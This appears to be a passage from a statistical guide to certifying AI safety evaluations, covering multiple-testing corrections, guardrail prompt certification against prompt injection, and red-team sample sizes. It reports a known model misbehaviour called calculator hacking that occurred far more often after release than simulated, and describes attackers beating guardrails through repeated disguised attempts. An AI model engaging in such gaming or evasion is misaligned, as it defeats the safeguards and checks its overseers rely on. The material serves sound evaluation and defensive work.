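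Conditional calibration also improves the knockoff filter, which finds the variables that matter in a regression by adding a synthetic copy of each one as a negative control and checking whether the real variable does better. Like AdaPT, the filter must make either no rejections or at least 20 when the FDR limit is 5%. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, calculate how much of the FDR limit the filter leaves unused and use it for an extra test of each variable the filter did not select. Their method never makes fewer rejections than the filter, and it gains most when few variables matter. It takes a small multiple of the filter's computing time.

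### The conditional false discovery rate

The conditional false discovery rate (cFDR) comes from genetics, where related diseases often share genetic causes. Andreassen, Thompson and colleagues used it to study two such disorders in *Improved Detection of Common Variants Associated with Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder* (2013). Each genetic variant has one p-value for the disease of interest and another for the related disease. The cFDR at p and q is the probability that a variant has no link to the disease of interest, given that the first p-value is at most p and the second is at most q.

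A red team could use the current model's p-values as the main ones and an earlier model's as the second set. For each probe, the evaluator counts the probes whose earlier p-value is no larger than its own, then counts how many of those also have a current p-value no larger than its own. The estimated cFDR is the probe's current p-value times the first count divided by the second. BH uses the same formula without the earlier p-values, so it multiplies the p-value by the total number of probes and divides by the number with a p-value at least as small.

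Suppose only A, C, E and F had small p-values on the earlier model:

| Probe | Current p-value | Earlier p-value | Estimate without earlier results | Estimated cFDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 |
| B | 0.00079 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.0075 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| E | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| F | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
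| G | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| H | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Without the earlier results, F's estimate is 8 × 0.0493/6, or 0.066. With those results, the comparison includes only A, C, E and F, all of which have current p-values at or below F's, so the estimate is 4 × 0.0493/4, or 0.049. An evaluator who flagged every probe with an estimate at or below 0.05 would add F to the five probes that BH flags.

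The estimated cFDR can never be smaller than the current p-value. If a developer has fixed a failure, the earlier model's bad result alone therefore can't cause the new model to be flagged.

### Why the estimate does not control the FDR

If the evaluator had decided in advance to test only probes with an earlier p-value of at most 0.04, BH on those four would have controlled the FDR, provided that the current and earlier p-values of harmless probes are independent. But B and D would not have been tested. Thresholding the cFDR avoids excluding them by running BH again for every probe, each time on the probes whose earlier p-values are no higher than that probe's. Each run controls the FDR among the probes it includes, but the procedure does not control it for the combined list.

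The probe with the smallest earlier p-value is in a family of one, so it gets no correction. The next probe is in a family of two, and so on. If all eight probes were exactly at tolerance, with independent and continuous p-values, the k-th probe in this order would have roughly an α/k chance of a false flag. At a nominal 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 13% for eight probes and about 23% for a hundred.

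Liley and Wallace (2021), in *Accurate error control in high-dimensional association testing using conditional false discovery rates*, prove that the actual FDR can be any multiple of the intended one. They consider a very large number of tests in which every real effect has two p-values of zero and all other p-values are uniform. By their formula, a threshold of 5% gives an FDR of 19% if 1% of the hypotheses are real effects.

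They had proposed a correction in 2015, but it was far too strict. Their newer method turns each pair of p-values into a single "v-value":

1. Leave out the hypothesis under test, or the whole block of hypotheses correlated with it.
2. Use the remaining data to find all the combinations of current and earlier p-values that would give an estimated cFDR at least as small as this hypothesis has.
3. Calculate the probability that a true null would produce one of those combinations. This is the v-value.
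4. Run BH, or a method that controls the FWER, on the v-values.

The data that shape the region in step 2 are independent of the hypothesis under test, so a v-value is a valid p-value if the assumed distribution of the earlier p-values under the null hypothesis is correct. In the example, if the earlier p-values of harmless probes are uniform, F's v-value is 0.047. This is above BH's sixth threshold of 0.0375, so the corrected method doesn't flag F.

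The fixed weights in the previous section did flag F from similar information, but they were based on a firm prior belief that earlier failures predict new ones. For the v-value, this relationship has to be estimated from the other seven probes. B and D also have small current p-values despite good results on the earlier model, so the battery provides little evidence that the earlier results are informative.

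The v-values are slightly correlated because each hypothesis helps shape the regions for the others. In simulations, Liley and Wallace found that BH on v-values still kept the FDR at its targets of 10% and 1%, even when the tests were correlated. The FDR exceeded the target when they did not leave out the hypothesis under test. Earlier cFDR methods had already gained power over ordinary p-values, and they report that the new method more than doubled that gain. Their motivating data contained about 100,000 pairs of p-values, so these gains may not carry over to a battery of fifty probes.

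### Conformal p-values and changes in the population

Earlier data can also provide the p-values themselves. A conformal p-value measures how extreme a new case is compared with a calibration set, which is made up of earlier cases that the analyst has set aside for this purpose. Suppose an evaluator has 99 ordinary conversations and a program that scores how suspicious a conversation looks. If two of the 99 score at least as high as a new conversation, the new one's conformal p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. This p-value is valid if the new conversation comes from the same population as the 99, because the new conversation is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100.

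When the population changes, the analyst can weight each calibration case by how much more common cases of its kind are in the new population. Suppose 20 of the 99 conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and Spanish has become four times as common relative to English. Each Spanish conversation gets a weight of 4 and each English one a weight of 1, so the weights total 159. If the new conversation and the two that outscore it are all Spanish, the weighted p-value is (8 + 4)/(159 + 4), or 0.074. If all three are English, it is (2 + 1)/(159 + 1), or 0.019.

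An evaluator who tests many conversations against one calibration set gets dependent p-values, since an unusual calibration set affects all of them. This dependence is positive when the p-values are unweighted, and BH then controls the FDR, but it may not be positive when they are weighted. In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different procedure with an exact guarantee. They left open whether BH also controls the FDR with weighted p-values, although it did in all their experiments.

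Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proves that it can fail by giving two counterexamples. Lim verifies both in exact arithmetic, so rounding or simulation error can't explain them. The smaller one has five calibration cases and two test cases, both true nulls, and its FDR is 80.02% at a target of 80%. The other is closer to a practical problem, with 80 calibration cases and eight test cases. Its FDR is 11.36% at a target of 10%, and its largest weight is 137 times the smallest.

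The failure in the larger example comes from a few kinds of case that are rare in the calibration set but carry great weight. By chance, the set may contain fewer of them than expected, which makes the p-values of true nulls too small. Lim adds a group of real effects whose shared p-value lies right at one of BH's thresholds. The same shortage pushes that p-value under the threshold, so BH rejects more hypotheses and loosens its cutoff in the runs where true nulls are most likely to be rejected.

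How far the FDR can exceed its target depends on the number of calibration cases n, the number of test cases m, the target q, and the ratio B of the largest weight to the smallest. Lim searched for configurations with a high FDR and found that when B was at most a tenth of n, the FDR exceeded q by at most a fraction 0.17 × √(Bm/(nq)) of q. With 100 test cases, a weight ratio of 5 and a target of 10%, the worst FDR would be about 13.8% with 1,000 calibration cases and about 11.2% with 10,000. In the most extreme configurations, where B was about ten times n, the FDR was about 1.5 times its target.

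These figures come from a search and are not guaranteed. Lim proves a bound that is about ten times larger. An evaluator can get a guarantee by running BH at a lower level based on that bound, but this takes a lot of data. At a target of 10% with 100 test cases, the proved excess falls to 30% of the target only when n is about 38,000 times B, which is 190,000 calibration cases for a weight ratio of 5. Lim recommends Jin and Candès's procedure instead for selecting cases that exceed a common threshold.

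## Certifying that a setting is safe: Learn then Test and clean results

Before a release, a developer often has to choose a setting as well as test a model. Suppose a filter scores each response for risk and blocks those above a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful responses but also more harmless ones, so the developer wants the most permissive threshold that is still safe. Each threshold considered for certification adds a chance of certifying one that is unsafe.

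Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, turned this kind of choice into a multiple testing problem. Their method takes the trained model as given and works as follows:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the test data.
2. Presume that every setting is unsafe. The null hypothesis for each is that its harmful rate, or some other average loss, exceeds the limit.
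3. Run all the settings on a fresh sample and calculate a p-value for each.
4. Apply a procedure that controls the FWER, such as Bonferroni, and certify the settings whose null hypotheses it rejects.
5. Use any certified setting. If there are none, the method recommends nothing.

With the FWER held to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every certified setting meets the limit. The developer can therefore pick the certified setting that works best in other respects, even when reusing the same data to choose.

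Suppose the developer tries five thresholds on the same 500 prompts, with a tolerance of 2%:

| Threshold | Harmless responses blocked | Harmful responses let through | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictest) | 30% | 1 | 0.0005 | certified | certified |
| 2 | 18% | 2 | 0.0026 | certified | certified |
| 3 | 9% | 4 | 0.028 | no | certified |
| 4 | 5% | 6 | 0.13 | no | no |
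| 5 | 2% | 9 | 0.46 | no | no |

Each p-value comes from applying the exact certification test described earlier at a rate of 2%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which applies the method to ending a model's reasoning early, explains that checking 2% is enough because any higher rate would make such a low count even less likely. Bonferroni's cutoff for five tests is 0.01, so it certifies thresholds 1 and 2, and the developer would choose threshold 2.

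The exact binomial test works here because a response is either harmful or not. For graded losses, such as severity scores between 0 and 1, the developer needs a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a p-value of exp(−2n(t − r)²) when the observed average r is below the limit t. It is very weak for rare failures. With two failures in 500, it gives 0.77, compared with 0.0026 from the exact test. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with one by Bentkus, which lowers the p-value to 0.007.

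### Fixed-sequence testing

The last column of the table comes from fixed-sequence testing. The developer fixes an order in advance, here from strictest to most permissive, tests each setting at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first one that fails. Threshold 3 passes with a p-value of 0.028 and threshold 4 fails, so the developer can use a filter that blocks 9% of harmless responses instead of 18%.

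No correction is necessary, because the developer cannot certify any unsafe setting without certifying the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This bound holds however the p-values depend on each other, which matters because all the settings are tested on the same prompts.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) uses this argument to decide which possible equipment failures in a power grid can skip a full check. Its p-values come from a random audit of a fixed set of cases, so the guarantee holds for that set wherever the cases came from. An AI developer could audit a random sample of last month's conversations in the same way, but the certificate would cover only that month's conversations.

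The order of testing greatly affects power. A developer who started from threshold 5 would stop at once with nothing certified. The guarantee holds even if the harmful rate doesn't rise steadily along the sequence. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes this point about its own scan of 200 thresholds. It tests each threshold at the full level, whereas Bonferroni would have tested each at 1/200 of that level.

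A rate that goes up and down can still end the sequence too early. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies a system that answers medical questions only when it is confident enough. The limit applies to the share of its answers that are wrong, so the strictest setting has the fewest answers to test. Suppose the system gives 40 answers at that setting and the limit is 10%. With no errors the p-value is 0.015, but a single error raises it to 0.08 and stops the procedure, even if looser settings with more data would have passed. The study therefore used a Bonferroni correction, testing twenty thresholds in each of two groups of questions at a level of 0.00125 per test. In 50 random splits of the data, no certified setting exceeded its limit on the test questions.

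Angelopoulos and colleagues offer some compromises. The developer can start from several points in the order and divide the error level among them, or use part of the data to find a promising order and the rest to test it. A more general method gives each setting a share of the error level and, once a setting is certified, passes its share on to others. In one of their image classification experiments with this method, the chosen setting broke a limit in about 10% of 1,000 data splits, matching the error level they had allowed.

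They also warn that the guarantee applies only to the average across all attacks. A filter certified to miss at most 10% of attacks could miss every attack of one kind, if that kind makes up no more than 10% of the total.

### Certifying the prompt of a guardrail

Many developers use a general-purpose language model as a guardrail, with a system prompt that specifies which texts to block. Often the model returns only "block" or "allow", so the developer has no threshold to adjust and has to search for a better prompt. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, propose two ways to do this. Both are designed to let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a limit.

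The simpler method, CPS, applies Learn then Test directly. It generates 20 prompts from training data, tests them on separate certification data with a Bonferroni correction, and picks the certified prompt that allows the largest number of harmless texts. If none of the 20 is certified, CPS returns nothing.

CRISP continues the search. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to block fewer harmless texts and one uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. Which prompts CRISP rewrites depends on earlier certification results, so the list of hypotheses is no longer fixed in advance and Bonferroni over the final list would not be valid. CRISP limits how much each test reveals:

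1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the prompt's missed-attack rate from the training data. If it is over the limit, stop there, without touching the certification data.
2. Otherwise calculate the same kind of bound from the certification data. If the training bound is higher, report the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training bound is not higher, report a rounded and more cautious estimate from the certification data, and charge the search for the extra information.

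Once the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, each new prompt depends only on the results reported so far. So before seeing the certification data, one could in principle draw a tree of all the prompts that CRISP might test. CRISP gives each branch a share of the total error level, and the shares add up to no more than that level, so the union bound covers the entire tree.

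The drawback is that the tests become much stricter as the search goes on. At an error level of 10%, the first check uses a significance level of about 3.7%, but after ten successful checks the next uses 0.03%. CPS tests each of its 20 prompts at 0.5%.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on prompt injection, in which an attacker sends a model instructions directly or hides them in text it reads. They used two datasets, BIPIA and Deepset, with two guardrail models and limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks. Each certificate had at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The table gives the shares of attacks missed and harmless texts allowed, both measured on separate test data.

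| Guardrail model and dataset | Limit | CPS: missed | CPS: allowed | CRISP: missed | CRISP: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | | 2% | 83% |
| | 20% | 5% | 97% | 13% | 95% |
| | 30% | 16% | 96% | 11% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, BIPIA | 10% | none certified | | 1% | 78% |
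| | 20% | none certified | | 14% | 85% |
| | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | | 4% | 94% |
| | 20% | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| | 30% | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, and CPS did so in eight. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. Prompts from three ordinary optimisers, which aim for the best average performance, missed between 7% and 40% of attacks. Where both CRISP and CPS certified a prompt, CRISP had no clear advantage, and on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini at the 10% limit it allowed far fewer harmless texts than CPS.

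Sample size explains some of CPS's failures. Deepset had 149 attacks for certification, so a prompt could miss no more than five (3.4%) and still pass at a limit of 10%. BIPIA had 903, enough for a prompt that missed about 16% to pass at a limit of 20%. CPS probably failed on BIPIA because of the prompts themselves, since its generator targets average accuracy, which doesn't favor unusually cautious prompts.

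The 10% error level applies to each certificate separately. CPS calculates one set of bounds and compares it with all three limits, so there is at least a 90% chance that all its certificates for one model and dataset are correct. CRISP starts a new search for each limit, so the chance that at least one of three certificates is wrong could be as high as 30%.

In practice, CRISP seems more cautious than it needs to be. Jawad and colleagues repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits. Every certified prompt met its limit on the test data, and the average missed-attack rate was 9% for a limit of 20%. The splits drew on the same pool of examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate datasets would be.

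Even the strictest of these limits allows one attack in ten to succeed, and an attacker can try again. Jawad and colleagues state that their certificates do not cover repeated attempts, attackers who adapt to the guardrail, or changes in the mix of attacks. They tested repeated attempts informally by giving an attacker up to 100 disguised versions of each of 30 attacks. The prompt from one ordinary optimiser let through at least one version of 80% of the attacks within 40 attempts. For CRISP's prompt with a 10% limit, the figure stayed at or below 7% after 100 attempts.

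This result is encouraging, but 7% of 30 attacks is only two, so the true rate could be almost 20%. A major drawback is that the GPT-4o mini guardrail used in this test blocked 42% of harmless BIPIA texts when CRISP ran with a 10% limit.

### How many prompts a certificate needs

If a probe produces no harmful responses in n independent prompts, the p-value at a tolerance of 2% is 0.98^n, which first falls below 0.05 at 149 prompts. Dividing 3 by the tolerance gives a quick estimate of this number, here 150. Certifying eight probes separately with Bonferroni takes 252 prompts per probe, as calculated earlier.

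Requiring no harmful responses at all takes fewer prompts than allowing some, but it fails many models whose true harmful rate is within the tolerance. The table shows the effect of allowing some harmful responses. Its last column assumes a model with a true harmful rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the tolerance.

| Harmful responses allowed | Prompts for one certificate at 0.05 | Prompts per probe for eight, with Bonferroni | Chance that the 0.5% model passes one test at 0.05 |
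|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 252 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 356 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 447 | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 531 | 87% |

The evaluator has to pick a row before the test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies for simulated robots, suggests collecting more data only while certification still looks feasible. It is safe to stop early when a model has no chance of passing, but giving it several chances to pass raises the error rate. Suppose an evaluator passes a model if it gives no harmful responses to 149 prompts, otherwise continues to 236 and allows one, and otherwise continues to 313 and allows two. A model exactly at the 2% tolerance would pass in 9.3% of evaluations, although each test on its own has an error rate below 5%.

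### One claim about all eight probes

If a developer wants to claim only that all eight probes are within tolerance, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for running eight tests. The evaluator tests each probe at the 0.05 level and makes the claim only if all eight pass. If the claim is false, at least one probe is over tolerance, and the evaluator would have to wrongly pass that probe to make the claim. The chance of that is at most 5%, whatever happens with the other seven.

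Statisticians call this the intersection–union principle. Equivalently, the evaluator can compare the largest of the eight p-values with 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same rule to certify that one setting meets several limits at once.

The difficulty is getting all eight probes to pass. If each passes with probability 0.9 and the results are independent, all eight pass only 43% of the time. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.5% on every probe. With 149 prompts per probe and no harmful responses allowed, it has a 0.47 chance of passing each probe and a 0.47^8 chance, or about 0.25%, of passing all eight. With about 720 prompts per probe and up to eight harmful responses allowed on each, its chance of passing all eight is about 90%.

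If seven of the eight probes pass the all-or-nothing test and one fails, the evaluator cannot certify the seven separately, because that would be a different claim with a different chance of error. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem by having the evaluator order the probes in advance and test each at 0.05 until one fails. If all eight pass, the evaluator can make the same claim as under the all-or-nothing test. If the sixth fails, the evaluator can still certify the first five. An evaluator who can choose an order in advance therefore has little reason to prefer the all-or-nothing test.

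### What a clean result proves

Kaur asks how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, should change someone's beliefs. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 attack prompts, is more than large enough for that rate. But at a rate of 0.1%, a model would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and the evaluator would need 2,995 prompts to meet the same 5% threshold.

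A low p-value can come with only weak evidence that one rate is more likely than another. Kaur measures this evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at an unacceptable rate divided by its probability at an acceptable one. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

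The 520 clean prompts provide little evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%, whether the alternative is a rate of 0.05% or a model that never fails. The ratio is 0.59 even for a model that never fails, so the evidence is not weak merely because 0.05% is close to 0.1%. The choice of alternative matters more at 1%, where the 299 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.05 when the alternative is a model that never fails and 0.22 when it is a model with a 0.5% rate.

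Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds, for a given testing budget. A clean result gives the strongest evidence of safety that the budget allows. Suppose an evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants to halve the odds that the failure rate is at an unacceptable level rather than at half that level. This is possible only if the unacceptable level is above about 0.0014%. For rarer failures, using a bigger benchmark is not practical.

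Software engineers have the same problem with extreme reliability targets. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can first prove that a program is correct on most of its inputs, they only have to sample the rest, and the number of runs falls in proportion to the share of inputs left. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model's responses, so evaluators of rare harms must rely on other evidence.

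Skilled attackers can provide some of this evidence. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. If the campaign would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure is much weaker evidence of safety. To estimate how often a campaign would break an unsafe model, a red team has to try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the result.

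### When the trials are not independent

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but trials that share a template may not be independent. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harmful rate varies randomly from one template to the next, as a more accurate alternative to the design effect.

Suppose a probe uses 30 templates with ten prompts each, and the true harmful rate is 1%. If responses are independent, the chance of a clean result is 4.9%. If responses within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives 12%, and the evaluator would need 43 templates to bring the chance below 5%. The design effect treats the 300 prompts as 158 independent ones and gives 20%, which is too pessimistic here. If each template either always works or never works, there are only 30 independent trials, and the chance of a clean result is 74%.

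Real attacks may be closer to the last case than a correlation of 0.1 suggests. In the Claude 2 evaluation that Kaur discusses, Anthropic noted that one of the flagged prompts had disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Those were repeated responses to a single prompt, but a template that reliably gets past a model's training could have the same effect on every prompt built from it.

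The problem disappears if the certificate covers only the 30 templates tested. Uneven failure then makes a clean result less likely. If one template has a harmful rate of 30% and the other 29 never fail, the average is 1%, but the chance of ten clean responses from the bad template is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. A model with a 1% rate on every template would have a 4.9% chance of a clean result, so the ordinary test remains valid. An evaluator can therefore certify a fixed list of attacks with relatively few prompts, but needs many more templates to certify a wider population of attacks.

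Kaur points out that an expert who attacks adaptively, trying a hundred prompts and choosing each after seeing the last response, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Counting trials this way could extend the guardrail certificates to repeated attempts. If a developer tests 29 independently chosen attacks, gives the attacker up to 100 attempts at each, and none succeeds, the developer can certify at the 0.05 level that fewer than 10% of such attacks would succeed within 100 attempts. That certificate would still cover only attackers who work in the same way. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops certificates for a related quantity, the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts.

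### From the test to real use

A judge that misses harmful responses makes every certified limit on their rate too low. If the judge catches only half of them, 149 clean results show that the true rate is below 4%, not 2%. As with false alarms, testing more prompts would not correct the error.

The test prompts may also differ from what users will send, and a clean result puts an upper bound on the harmful rate only for the population of prompts the evaluator sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. However, attack prompts would be expected to differ from ordinary queries, and there was no large collection of real attacks for comparison.

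OpenAI tried to reduce this gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by having the new model write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model. The study aimed to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 responses. A known kind, which the researchers call calculator hacking, shows how far off such a certificate could be. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, which is below the study's limit, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 12 times the limit. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, especially in how the model's tools worked, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

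## Comparing several models on one battery

Evaluators often run one battery on several models, for example to pick the safest candidate version or to rank competing products. For each probe, they test the null hypothesis that two models have equal harmful rates.

The number of null hypotheses grows quickly. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k models, and comparing every pair on each probe separately multiplies this by the number of probes:

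| Models | Pairs | Tests with eight probes | Bonferroni threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.00625 |
| 4 | 6 | 48 | 0.0010 |
| 6 | 15 | 120 | 0.00042 |
| 10 | 45 | 360 | 0.00014 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,520 | 0.00003 |

A narrower question gives a smaller family of tests. If a developer only wants to know whether any of five candidates differs from the current model, the family has 40 tests instead of 120. As with any family, the developer has to choose it before seeing the results.

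### Why shared prompts make the tests dependent

When two models answer the same prompts, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model responded harmfully, because prompts that both fail or both pass don't help show which model is worse. Suppose one model responds harmfully to 14 of 200 prompts and another to five, with four of those prompts in common. The first model alone failed ten prompts, and the second alone failed one. If the harmful rates are equal, each of these 11 prompts is equally likely to be one that the first or the second model failed, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one has a probability of 0.012. A test that treated the two sets of responses as independent would give about 0.034.

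Sharing prompts also makes the tests of different pairs of models correlated. Each model answers the battery once, so the same responses are used in every comparison that involves it. If the sample contains many prompts that one model handles badly, that model looks worse than all the others at once.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six pairwise tests had an FWER of 19.2% without correction, compared with 26.5% if they had been independent. Bonferroni lowered the FWER to 4.2%, so it was only slightly stricter than necessary for a 5% limit.

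### The max-T method

The max-T method estimates the dependence from the data and sets the cutoff accordingly. One version uses the bootstrap:

1. For each pair of models, divide the difference in harmful rates by its standard error. This is the pair's T statistic.
2. Draw a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping all the models' results on a prompt together.
3. Recalculate every T statistic after subtracting the difference in the original data, so that the resampled statistics vary around zero.
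4. Record the largest absolute value across all pairs.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the cutoff for every pair.

The maxima reflect any correlation between the tests, as Cherian and Candès's simultaneous bounds do, so the cutoff can be lower than Bonferroni's. Max-T accounts for the correlations by resampling, so it doesn't need them as an input the way conditional calibration does. However, max-T's guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

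When comparing models, max-T offers a modest gain over Bonferroni. In large samples with equally variable differences, the max-T cutoff for four models is 2.57, against 2.64 for Bonferroni, and for ten models it is 3.16, against 3.26. The lower cutoffs reduce the number of prompts needed by about 5%. The reduction could be larger if the family also includes overlapping probes that score the same responses, since those tests can be much more strongly correlated.

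### How the corrections performed in simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared correction methods while developing *evalstats*, a software library for small AI evaluations. The simulations for binary scores used pass rates from 2% to 98%, 15 to 1,000 items, and groups of three, five, ten or 20 models, with 500 simulated evaluations per combination. The intended FWER was 5%. Power was the share of evaluations in which the truly best model differed significantly from every other model, a demanding standard when there are 19 others.

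| Method | FWER | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| BH | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Romano–Wolf is a stepwise version of max-T that drops the rejected pairs and recalculates the maximum over the rest. Westfall–Young uses permutations instead of the bootstrap. Replacing Bonferroni with max-T, or Holm with Romano–Wolf, added only about one percentage point of power. (Holm and Bonferroni corrected p-values from a version of McNemar's test, while the resampling methods used their own statistics, so dependence may not explain the whole difference.)

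Shaffer's procedure gains power over Holm's using only the logical relations among the pairwise hypotheses. If models A and B differ, any third model must differ from at least one of them. Four models give six pairwise null hypotheses. After the first is rejected, at most three of the remaining five can be true, so Shaffer's next threshold is α/3, whereas Holm's is α/5.

BH had the highest power, but its 2.5% error rate could be misleading. Arawjo measured that rate with no real differences between the models, which is the only situation in which BH also controls the FWER.

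Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. Even with 30 or more items, Shaffer is the better choice for all comparisons if any model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome, because resampling can then produce too many false positives. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time would give fewer than five harmful responses to 200 prompts in about 95% of evaluations. Most red teams testing models that rarely respond harmfully should therefore use Shaffer, which also needs much less computation.

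### How large a gap has to be

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined how many leaderboard gaps are large enough to detect reliably. The main data covered five open-weight models on four Open LLM Leaderboard tasks, giving ten pairs of models per task and 40 in total. A pair counted as resolved if the task had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at the 5% level.

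Detecting a gap δ between two models takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² questions, where σ² is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question. Giving both models the same questions reduces σ² because they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. In these data, the median unpaired comparison needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

Bonferroni for 40 tests replaces 1.96 with 3.23. This multiplies the required sample by about 2.11 and leaves three more pairs unresolved:

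| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved without correction | Unresolved with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. Resolution requires a test statistic of 2.80, while significance requires only 1.96. On one task, a gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 although the task had only about half the questions needed to resolve it. (An exact test gave 0.054.)

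The five-point boundary doesn't apply to harmful rates, which vary less because they are close to zero. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.3, detecting a two-point gap around 50% takes about 6,900 prompts, while detecting the difference between harmful rates of 2% and 4% takes about 820. With a Bonferroni correction over 120 tests, the second figure rises to about 2,000 prompts per probe, ten times as many as in the running example.

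Kotawala also examined the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four pairs were unresolved, with or without a correction for nine comparisons. But which models are adjacent depends on the results, so it is safer to correct for all 45 pairs. By Kotawala's figures, a fifth pair then just misses the target, because it needs about 12,400 questions.

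Clustering increased the number of questions needed more than multiple testing did. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions seemed enough to resolve that gap before Kotawala accounted for clustering. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised the number to 13,621, because much of the gap came from particular subjects. A red team would face the same problem if one model's advantage came from a few templates.

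### One statistical model for all the comparisons

Mandujano Reyes proposes analysing all the models together, treating each score as the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a question effect and random noise. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) then tests in a single step whether all the models are equally good. Taking out the question effects removes variation unrelated to the differences between models.

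The real data came from six models with about seven billion parameters each, tested on the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when the analysis ignored which question each score came from. Of the 15 pairwise comparisons, five had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction.

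The overall test limits false positives only for the claim that some difference exists. If one model is much worse than five equal ones, the test will almost always be significant, and uncorrected comparisons among the five could still show false differences. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends corrected pairwise tests after a significant result. Since Holm already controls the FWER, running the overall test first adds no protection and may reduce power.

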